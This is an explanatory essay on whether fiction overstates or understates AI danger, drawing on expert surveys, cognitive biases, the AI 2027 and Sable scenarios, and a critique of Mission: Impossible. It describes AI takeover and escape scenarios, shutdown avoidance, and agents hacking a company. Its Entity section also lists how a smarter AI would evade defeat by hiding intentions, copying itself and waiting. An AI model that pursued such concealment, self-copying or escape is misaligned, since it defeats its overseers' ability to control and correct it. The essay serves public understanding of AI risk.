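# Does fiction overstate or understate the danger of AI?

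## How the needs of a story shape what fiction shows about AI

Stories about artificial minds are older than the science. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers kill every human being but one. Computer scientists began to call their work "artificial intelligence" (AI) in the 1950s, and novelists and film-makers have kept returning to the subject ever since. During the 2020s, as AI systems became able to write, program and carry out tasks on their own, the question of whether advanced AI could do great harm, or even cause human extinction, moved from fiction into politics. Some people who doubt the danger blame films for the fear of it, while some who warn of it blame films for making it look easy to survive.

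A single film can both overstate and understate the danger of AI. James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) may well exaggerate the likelihood that an AI would attack people while playing down the likelihood that people would lose. In the film, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. A viewer who took this as a guide to the future would expect a powerful AI to turn on people. But by the time Skynet sends its killer back to 1984, the human resistance has already beaten it, and the assassination is a last attempt to reverse the defeat. The same viewer would therefore also expect people with courage and a good commander to defeat a machine that once controlled a nuclear arsenal.

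### What writers need from an AI

Writers pick events that will hold an audience, then alter them to hold it better, so their plots are not a random sample of possible futures. This selection and reshaping is the storytelling filter, and it affects plots about AI at several points.

A plot needs conflict, and an AI that reliably books hospital appointments gives a writer almost nothing to write about. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft without trouble, and the drama aboard begins when it reports a fault that does not exist. The conflict need not be violent. In *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with an AI and she leaves him. But an attack is the simplest kind and needs little explanation, so the need for conflict raises the share of stories in which AI acts against people.

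The opponent also needs motives that an audience can follow and an actor can easily portray, such as revenge, pride or a wish to be free. A real system might act against people for a duller, instrumental reason, meaning that doing so helps it reach another goal. A machine with a task to finish, for example, has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't finish the task once it is off. HAL comes close to this when it kills to protect its mission, though audiences better remember the scene in which it says it is afraid. It is unclear whether giving machines human motives makes an attack seem more or less likely. Hateful machines make AI look hostile, but someone who has learned to watch for hatred may relax on finding none.

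Suspense, by contrast, requires the two sides to be fairly evenly matched, so that the audience doesn't know who will win. A superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, could plausibly prepare in secret and win before anyone noticed a fight. Writers therefore handicap the machine. They give it a central core that someone can blow up, or have it announce its intentions early and send its robots one at a time. Each handicap makes human defeat look less likely than it would be against a superintelligence without it.

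Audiences often like endings in which the hero's choice decides the outcome, which favours human victory, although some audiences also like tragedies. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) ends with a computer in control of the world. An ending also has to happen at a particular moment. If people lost control of their affairs over forty years, through thousands of sensible-looking decisions to hand work to machines, there would be no single moment to show. A writer who kills everyone has no characters left to follow, so films tend to threaten the whole species but leave a few people alive.

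### The three parts of "danger"

The word "danger" is confusing here because it covers at least three things, and these pressures do not all affect the same one. The first is the chance of conflict, which is the probability that advanced AI comes to act against people. The second is the chance of human defeat if such a conflict happens. The third is the size of the harm, which is how much people suffer, whoever wins.

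Write *c* for the chance of conflict and *d* for the chance of human defeat. The probability that people lose to AI is then *c* × *d*. If *L* is the harm when people lose and *W* the harm when they win, the expected harm from conflict is

*c* × [*d* × *L* + (1 − *d*) × *W*].

The term with *W* is easy to forget. In *The Terminator* people win, so *d* looks small, yet they win after a nuclear war. A story can be cheerful about the outcome of the struggle and dreadful about its cost. (Accidents and deliberate misuse of AI by people would add further harm, which this expression leaves out.)

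The probability of losing to AI is the probability of a conflict multiplied by the probability of defeat if there is one, so errors in opposite directions can cancel or nearly cancel. Someone who thinks conflict is three times as likely as it is, and defeat a third as likely as it is, will get the probability of losing exactly right but be badly wrong about what to prepare for.

### A formula for the filter

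The selecting half of the filter has a simple mathematical form. An outcome's share of stories is proportional to its real probability times its value as a story. In symbols, if outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and story value *vᵢ*, its share of stories *sᵢ* is

*sᵢ* = *pᵢvᵢ* / (*p₁v₁* + *p₂v₂* + … + *pₙvₙ*).

Story value here is a relative weight that reflects the choices of writers, publishers, studios and ticket buyers. An outcome with value 20 is twenty times as likely to become a story as an equally probable outcome with value 1.

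Suppose AI could lead to one of three futures: it succeeds quietly, people and machines fight a long and contested struggle, or people lose suddenly with no real fight. Suppose also that quiet success is by far the most probable, but only the struggle would make a good film.

| Outcome | Real probability | Story value | Probability × value | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet success | 80% | 1 | 0.8 | about 28% |
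| Contested struggle | 10% | 20 | 2.0 | about 69% |
| Sudden defeat | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | about 3% |

The products add up to 2.9, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Conflict of either kind has a real probability of 20% but appears in about 72% of the stories, which makes danger as a whole look far too likely. Sudden defeat, however, falls from 10% to about 3%. It makes up half of the real probability of conflict but only roughly one in twenty of the stories that contain a conflict.

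The total of 2.9 is also the average story value, weighted by real probability. The filter inflates any outcome whose value is above this average and shrinks any outcome below it. Quiet success and sudden defeat, the best and worst futures, both have a value of 1 because neither contains much of a plot, so the filter shrinks each to about a third of its real probability.

Whether the filter makes fiction overstate or understate human defeat overall depends on how much audiences like tragedy, which the table doesn't specify. Suppose people would really win half of the contested struggles, so that the true probability of human defeat, slow or sudden, is 15%. If audiences much prefer victories, with story values of 36 for a struggle that people win and 4 for one they lose, about 10% of stories show defeat of either kind, and fiction understates it. If audiences like both endings equally, with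 story values of 20 each, about 38% of stories show defeat, and fiction overstates it more than twofold. The argument from the needs of a story therefore supports fairly firm predictions about conflict and sudden defeat, but a much weaker one about defeat in general. Finding the real shares requires counting actual works.

In principle, a viewer could run the formula backwards by dividing each outcome's share of stories by its story value, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Doing this with the figures in the table gives the original 80%, 10% and 10%. In practice, nobody knows the true story values. But a viewer who skips the correction will overrate the futures that make good stories, an error that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls good-story bias.

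Writers sample from what they can imagine, much of which comes from earlier stories, whereas the formula assumes they sample from the real future. The formula also doesn't account for writers reshaping the future. It implies that time travel, whose real probability is zero or close to it, should hardly ever appear in fiction. A handicapped superintelligence is a similar case, because the writer has turned one kind of future into another that makes a better story.

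### Overstated compared with what?

The example works because someone made up its true probabilities. Nobody knows them for real AI, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) states that no scientific method can determine the odds. We have only the judgement of people who study the subject, and it varies a great deal with the size of the harm in question.

The newest expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of a standing panel in May and June 2026. It asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert answered 2% if progress is slow and AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans in mental and physical work. For a far smaller event,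 which kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert answered 62%, while members of the public answered 35%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires an AI that is hostile to people.

*Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, set its threshold between those two, at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The experts estimated that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered each had a more than 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years.

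Medians don't show how much researchers disagree. The best evidence of that is an older and larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted in October 2023 and published two years later. It collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Still, 68% thought that machines able to outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad result.

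One version of the question asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 researchers who received it gave a median answer of 5%. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Even without the most extreme tenth of the answers, estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

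These survey numbers offer only limited support for an argument about films. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, have no special skill at forecasting. Some answers also depended heavily on wording. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, even though the two questions sound much the same. The forecast for tasks was also thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey, so the 2023 answers may already be out of date.

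The answers on extinction seem more reliable than the answers about dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by the group that ran it, points out that the survey asked about extinction in four different wordings, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The four wordings could still share a bias. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he had declined to take part because the questions took the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. In the survey behind Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, where researchers chose the subject themselves, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two results are compatible, since a person can put 5% on extinction and worry more about misinformation, but the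 second suggests that many of the people who answered 5% gave a number only because they were asked for one.

Well-known individuals are no closer to agreement on how likely AI doom is. Axios lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, while it lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, as considering doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of them use "doom" to mean extinction, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, has offered 10% to 20% but says that anyone who gives such figures is "just making a wild guess". Kauk asked 241 language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Their answers clustered around 10%, most likely because their training data included published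 human estimates.

These surveys are also hard to compare with fiction because the researchers gave only one probability, for the final outcome. An answer of 5% could mean a 50% chance of conflict and a 10% chance of losing it, or a 10% chance of conflict and a 50% chance of losing it. It could also include catastrophes in which no AI turns on anyone, such as terrorists using an obedient system to design a pathogen. The figures are therefore useful for checking claims about how often humanity comes to ruin in stories, but nearly useless for checking claims about how often machines rebel.

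Even the first kind of test doesn't give a single answer. Suppose one in ten AI stories ended with humanity permanently defeated. That would be twice the median probability that the 1,321 researchers gave for this outcome, but lower than the mean, so whether the stories overstate or understate the danger would depend on which average is used.

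## The case that fiction overstates the danger

People who think fiction exaggerates the danger argue from how writers build plots and how audiences remember them, because nobody has measured how often real machines would rebel. Their argument is much more about how likely conflict is than about how likely humans are to lose.

### Hostile machines are easy to remember

Peaceful AI makes a dull plot, so hostile AI takes up more than its share of stories. This can distort readers' sense of the danger, because people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, reports a likely example. Americans who were asked how often various things kill people thought accidents killed about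 as many as disease did, probably because accidents are in the news more often. Disease actually killed roughly fifteen times as many.

People who doubt their impression of how common a cause of death is can look up the statistics. For most of the past century, no such data existed for hostile AI, and almost every example a person could recall was fictional evidence, an invented event used in place of an observed one. News coverage may make this worse. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that frightening stories draw bigger audiences than happy ones, and that companies and commentators have learned to profit from this.

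All this explains how someone could come to fear AI without good evidence, but it can't show that the fear is wrong. Plane crashes are easy to remember too, and they do happen. People can also now think of real incidents as well as films. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Human drives in machines

Writers also give their machines human drives. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Intelligence, he argues, is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which favored ancestors who fought for rank and territory. A machine built by engineers doesn't have that history, so Pinker sees no reason why it would try to conquer people.

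Pinker has not softened his view since. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* quote him ridiculing the idea that an intelligent tool will develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that makes paperclips out of human bodies. In late November, Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, interviewed him on a podcast about, among other things, whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

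Yann LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, reasons similarly. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports his answer when an interviewer in India asked about world domination. He said people expect a superintelligence to dominate because humans are the only intelligent creatures they know, but that the human urge to dominate comes from being social animals who crave prestige. "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them," he added, and "of course, we won't do that." Elsewhere he has noted that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves live in hierarchies and compete for rank, while orangutans are clever but mostly solitary and show no such drive. He expects AI to resemble a brilliant political aide who doesn't want the politician's job.

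The usual reply is that an AI doesn't need a wish to dominate, because an instrumental motive is enough. Safety researchers add that such motives should be common, an idea they call instrumental convergence: very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. (Even Skynet, in the films, attacks when its operators try to switch it off.)

The paperclip maximiser is an example of this reply, so the dominance argument doesn't apply to it. Pinker separately objects that an AI smart enough to outwit humanity would hardly misunderstand what people meant by "make paperclips". But his dominance argument weakens this objection, because if being smart is different from wanting something, a machine could understand what people want and still not want it.

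LeCun's comments on the Hugging Face hack raise a similar difficulty. When Forlini (2026) asked him about it in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He meant this as reassurance, but if agents with no urge to dominate can break into another company while following instructions, lacking that urge is not much protection. His confidence then has to rest on people building better sandboxes, an engineering claim that has little to do with apes. The remark about hardwiring is also weak, because developers train language models on examples and feedback and can't simply choose which motives to leave out.

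*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun also told an audience in Seoul in October that AI takeover is science fiction, partly because AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule. If he is right, people will have time to notice problems and correct them, which would lower the chance of both conflict and human defeat, whatever goals the machines have.

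In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Arepo (2026) criticises the idea behind the instrumental reply. Arepo argues that people define it so loosely that it has made almost no testable predictions, and that on its most charitable reading it describes AI behaviour poorly. If that is right, nobody should infer a high chance of conflict from the idea alone. But Pinker and LeCun need to show that a machine without a lust for power is safe, and doubts about one route to conflict don't establish that.

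The argument that fiction overstates the danger is strongest against the motives that films give machines. A viewer might think there is a 15% chance that machines will rebel out of pride, and no chance that they will act against people as a means to some other end. That viewer is probably wrong about the reasons, but the total of 15% could still be about right.

### Skynet as a charismatic threat

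In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) accept that a hostile superintelligence is possible and might come soon, and ask how much people should worry about it.

Agar and Vilaça start from charisma, which the sociologist Max Weber described as a quality that leads people to treat someone as set apart, with superhuman or at least exceptional powers. They extend the idea from leaders to threats, and compare it with conservation, where the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Skynet is like the tiger. It is enormously powerful, and no human could learn to follow its thinking, whereas a novice at chess can at least hope to become a grandmaster. Climate change is more like the mole-rat. They remark that people in rich countries mostly experience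 it as unexpectedly bad weather and turbulence on the way to a holiday.

Charismatic threats also make stories that spread. Agar and Vilaça draw on the economist Robert Shiller, whose *Narrative Economics* (2019) describes how simple stories go viral and change what people do with their money. For example, the story that cryptocurrency is the future of money keeps people investing despite repeated scandals. Agar and Vilaça argue that stories about extinction spread in the same way, and that hardly anyone needs to be told what Skynet is. *The Terminator* also came up in 2023 when Elon Musk discussed superintelligence with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister.

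Those who think fiction overstates the danger also argue that it draws worry away from other problems. The psychologist Elke Weber, writing about climate change in 2010, argued that people have a "finite pool of worry" because their attention is limited. Unless the pool grows, more worry about one threat means less for the others. Worry about Skynet would therefore leave less for climate change, or for less dramatic effects of AI such as lost jobs and the electricity that training consumes.

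Agar and Vilaça distinguish between intrinsic causes of worry, which are new evidence about a threat, and extrinsic causes, which are anything else that changes how much people worry. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus infects most of humanity, was an extrinsic cause because it made viewers nervous about fungi without giving them any evidence. A scientific paper reporting that related fungi had begun to infect mice would be an intrinsic cause. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, but they attribute part of the rise in concern to films and conclude that people tend to worry about the threat more than it deserves.

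To conclude that people worry too much, they would need to know how much worry is justified, which depends on how likely a hostile superintelligence is and how soon it could arrive. "We offer no such analysis here," they write. Without one, they can show that some worry has a bad source, but not that there is too much worry overall. Suppose the evidence justifies ten units of worry, but most people have barely looked at it and have only four. Films add three more. Those three are extrinsic, but the total of seven is still too low.

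Agar and Vilaça accept that a film about climate change could bring public worry closer to the right level without offering new evidence. They discuss *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), which drew attention to the climate by showing a sudden ice age that scientists don't take seriously. *The Terminator* may have done the same for AI.

Surveys of people who have plenty of other information about AI can help show how much films influence their views. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Researchers have seen *The Terminator* too, so films may still have influenced them, but the result makes it harder to attribute the worry mainly to ignorance of the technology.

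### Does one worry displace another?

Commentators who aren't concerned with Skynet's appeal also claim that fear of extinction diverts concern from other problems. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, applies this claim to tech executives' warnings. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies has made matters worse.

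The Covid-19 pandemic let psychologists test whether worry works this way. If the pool is finite, a frightening new disease should have reduced worry about climate change. Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that residents had come to see climate change as less of a risk, and the residents rated it a bigger threat than the virus.

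Elke Weber herself helped with a later test, *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (Matthew Sisco, Sara Constantino and colleagues, 2023). It found that people who became more worried about the pandemic did not worry less about the climate, and that the two worries tended to rise together. But as the pandemic took up more of people's attention, climate change received less.

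In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harms such as bias, or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

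Reading a few headlines is much weaker exposure than forty years of *Terminator* films, and these experiments can't exclude a slow effect. Still, they provide little support for Agar and Vilaça's argument as a claim about how worried people feel. The results are more compatible with a claim about attention. A newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited sitting days, so a subject can lose its place even while people remain just as anxious about it.

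### Detail and the conjunction fallacy

A good story is full of detail, which makes it vivid but less probable. Whatever the chance that AI kills everyone, the chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 with a virus must be smaller, because it requires everything the first event requires and more besides. For any two events *A* and *B*,

*P*(*A* and *B*) ≤ *P*(*A*).

People commit what Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy when they rate a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone. Their paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland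 and that the two countries would completely suspend relations.

| What the forecasters estimated for 1983 | Average estimate (geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| Suspension of relations | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% |
| Dramatic rise in oil prices and 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.36% |

The forecasters rated the suspension of relations more than three times as likely when it came with an invasion, though every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Few people could probably think of a reason for the two powers to break off relations until the invasion gave them one. Storytellers supply reasons of this kind all the time.

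Some of the best-known warnings about AI are stories too. In April 2025 Alexander and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast told as a story that runs from the AI agents of 2025 to superintelligence. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes from the darker of its two endings. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have made it safe, and it cures most diseases and ends poverty. It then covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the few survivors.

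Each step seems to follow from the last, and a reader is unlikely to multiply the probabilities. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 35% chance. At 70% per step, it is below 3%. The date can also mislead. Pinker notes that 2027 was the authors' modal (single most likely) year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think the events are far more likely to happen after 2027.

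Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic safety researchers, included a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI named Sable escapes its developer's control, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. People come to depend on AI for treatments, and eventually Sable no longer needs people.

In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, 2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that such warnings, like films, have too few characters and too many turning points. *The Imitation Game* (2014) shows about six mathematicians breaking the German codes, when thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park. Doom scenarios likewise tend to feature one superintelligence that pulls ahead of everyone at one decisive moment, whereas companies run many copies of a model for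 many customers, some of whom could use theirs for defence. Lee also thought that the scenarios tacitly give AI human greed and ambition, and he noted that a chatbot starts afresh with each conversation. The point about chatbots is much weaker now that agents pursue tasks on their own. His point about the missing characters has held up better, provided that the defenders' copies would actually work for the defenders.

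The defence of both scenarios is that they illustrate one path among many. *AI 2027* has a second ending, in which developers slow down and people survive, and it presents its narrative as a way to make a forecast concrete enough to criticise. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can predict the outcome but not the route, just as someone playing a strong chess program can't foresee its moves but can be fairly sure of losing.

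The reply is logically correct. If there were twenty independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18%. A sceptic who shows that Sable's plan is far-fetched has shown very little about the other nineteen. People are also bad at this calculation. In an experiment published by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in 1973, most participants preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to a bet on a single draw with a 50% chance. But they preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance). They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one of several would. A vivid scenario can therefore make one path look too likely while readers underestimate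 the combined chance of all the paths.

A story can't establish that the other paths exist, however. That requires an argument that doesn't depend on a plot, such as the one in *The Problem*, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares. *The Problem* claims that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligent systems will very probably pursue goals, that the goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building such systems would be lethally dangerous. This argument still needs all four claims to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 81%.

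Sceptics have long attacked such chains of conditions. In 2014 the engineer Alan Winfield, quoted in Scientific American, listed five conditions for disaster, from building human-equivalent AI to failing to pull the plug, and judged the disaster possible but improbable. Pinker disputes an early condition because he doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit. Alexander (2026) answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument depends on no philosophical claim, only on this progress continuing past the human level. Winfield's condition that AI must improve itself has also become less speculative. Lee pointed out in 2024 that Meta was already using its language models to filter and generate training data for their successors, though he expected the process to stay gradual and to need people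 for many years.

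## The case that fiction understates the danger

Those who think fiction understates the danger argue that its hostile machines are too easy to beat, and that audiences seldom see the worst outcomes because they make poor entertainment. They can accept that writers produce too many hostile machines, since someone who has watched dozens of robot rebellions may expect too many of them and still be wrong about how one would end.

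### Good-story bias

The term good-story bias comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of disasters that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom gives the idea a single paragraph, under a heading that ends in a question mark. His argument has three premises:

1. People judge which futures are realistic largely by what they have seen in films and on television and read in novels.
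2. Writers seldom tell stories that would bore an audience, such as one in which everybody dies at once without warning.
3. A future that people seldom meet in stories feels far-fetched to them, even if it is quite likely.

Bostrom supposes that people's intuitions about the future come from fiction, offering only the remark that much of what they hear about the future is entertainment. That was truer in 2002 than it is now that AI is in the news every day. To support his claim that boring stories rarely get told, he asks readers when they last saw a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to take its place. He thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an invasion of robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

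He concludes that people who suspect themselves of this bias may want to give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones. The effect, he writes, would be to shift probability towards the existential risks that are hard to turn into a story that sells, and "possibly to increase the probability of the existential risks as a group".

That "possibly" is easy to lose. An early version of LessWrong's wiki entry *Good-Story Bias* mentioned only that people might underestimate a disaster that kills everyone quickly, because it makes a boring story. (An editor later cut the sentence, saying the point didn't seem prominent in the bias itself.) A future in which AI causes no disaster is boring too, so Bostrom's argument doesn't support the conclusion readers could easily draw from that sentence, that AI must be more dangerous than people think.

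Suppose a film-goer gives a 50% chance to quiet success, 48% to a great struggle that people win and 2% to sudden extinction, and that the struggle has twelve times the story value of either alternative. Correcting for this by dividing the 48 by 12 and rescaling gives about 89% for quiet success, 7% for the struggle and 4% for extinction, so the chance of extinction nearly doubles. But if the film-goer had expected people to lose half of those struggles, the total chance of ruin would fall from 26% to about 7%. Whether the chance of ruin rises or falls therefore depends on how the film-goer expects the struggles to end. In both cases sudden extinction stays one twenty-fifth as likely as quiet success, because the two have the same story value.

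The argument also implies that the best-known AI disaster is less likely. In a footnote, Bostrom called the chance that robots of roughly human ability will exterminate people in a conventional war "extremely small", and noted that the idea is common in the mass media. He took a badly programmed superintelligence much more seriously. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing that person in the process. He ranked this risk fourth among the sudden ways intelligent life could end, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

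Bostrom also thought it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%. That was his subjective opinion about all the risks together, and someone could accept everything he wrote about stories and still choose a much lower number.

### Why the opponent has to be beatable

Good-story bias is about which futures become stories. A separate argument, the fair-fight argument, is that a writer who puts a superintelligence in a story has to make it an opponent that people can beat.

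Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told the film magazine Empire in 2023 that "all AI movies get it really, really wrong." He explained that people make these films for other people, and generally about people. But he answered "not really" when it came to whether that year's malicious machines were a terrifying vision of the future, so his remarks could reassure a reader as easily as alarm one.

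Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014) argues that humans steer the future because they are the cleverest species, with muscles and laser guns mattering little, and that they will give up control when machines become cleverer still. In the book's opening scene, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies has reprinted, a Terminator machine-guns a university IT department to destroy one program, stored on a small laptop, that Skynet inexplicably fears.

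A film about people usually needs them to affect the outcome. Vice's *The Pop Singularity of 'Transcendence'* quotes the writer James Barrat, who says Hollywood gives the advantage to unorthodox experts just crazy enough to stand a chance. He thinks that outside Hollywood, the AI would "mop the floor with the humans".

Film-makers are open about this. Christopher McQuarrie, who directed the two most recent *Mission: Impossible* films, both with an AI as the villain, said he wanted to give audiences a release for the anxiety about technology that they brought with them. In /Film's *Christopher McQuarrie Likens Mission*, he compares this to *Top Gun* (1986), which he says showed audiences worried about the Cold War "a way out". His co-writer Erik Jendresen says in Creative Screenwriting's *Erik Jendresen Talks Mission Impossible 7* that the principles of villainy stayed the same even for this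 new kind of villain. The heroes, he says, need to understand it before they can stop it or limit the damage, which rules out an opponent too clever for them to understand.

### How the Entity loses

McQuarrie's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) shows how many mistakes a powerful AI has to make before people can defeat it. Its villain, the Entity, is a rogue AI that is taking over the world's nuclear weapons. In *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Part 1 AI Takeaways*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) points out that in the previous film, *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), the Entity can already predict what people will do, hack any communication device and convincingly imitate anyone. Disconnecting a computer from the internet doesn't protect it, because the Entity can blackmail the people who use it. The heroes even discuss the possibility that whatever they do is part of its plan.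 Mowshowitz thinks the film makes it very clear why humanity can't win and then ignores the problem.

To defeat the Entity, the heroes need its original source code, which is in a module called the Podkova aboard a sunken Russian submarine. WBUR (2025) describes the key they need as the only way to defeat the Entity. A more capable opponent would have rewritten itself until the old code was useless, or had someone destroy the wreck before anyone went looking for it, but then the heroes would have nothing to chase. Tom Gunning, in *Impossible Reality*, traces such objects back to the film serials of the 1910s. Pearl White, the star of *The Perils of Pauline* (1914), called the object everyone is after "the weenie", and Alfred Hitchcock called it a MacGuffin.

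The Entity then shows its enemy, the agent Ethan Hunt (Tom Cruise), a vision of nuclear war and demands access to a digital bunker in South Africa, which it needs to survive. Hunt now knows where it wants to go and that it has nowhere else. A better strategist would have said nothing or named the wrong bunker. It would also have put copies of itself in hundreds of data centres before threatening anyone. A course blog at Vanderbilt University similarly argues that a computer that could take over the world would have no reason to share its master plan like a James Bond villain.

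Hunt's team gets the submarine's position from an exiled CIA analyst who happens to have memorised it and transmits it to Hunt at sea. If the Entity could reach that transmission, it could send Hunt to an empty piece of seabed by changing a digit. Its best attempt to stop him is a failed attack by a human follower aboard an American submarine.

The Entity takes over the nuclear powers' weapons gradually, so the characters know they have three days left. An AI with its abilities could have waited until it controlled every arsenal before letting anyone notice. It might also have left the missiles alone, since a nuclear war would destroy power stations and factories it could use.

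At the end of the film, Hunt plugs malware into the Podkova while parachuting from a burning plane. This fools the Entity into entering a portable drive instead of the bunker, and Hunt's colleague Grace traps it there just before the missiles launch. The trick works only if an AI that has been predicting everyone's moves fails to suspect a decoy, enters the drive without testing it, and leaves no copy of itself behind.

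Mowshowitz had hoped that in the second film the old code would fail to work on the Entity and everyone would die. He expected the writers to invent a way for Hunt to succeed anyway, and they did.

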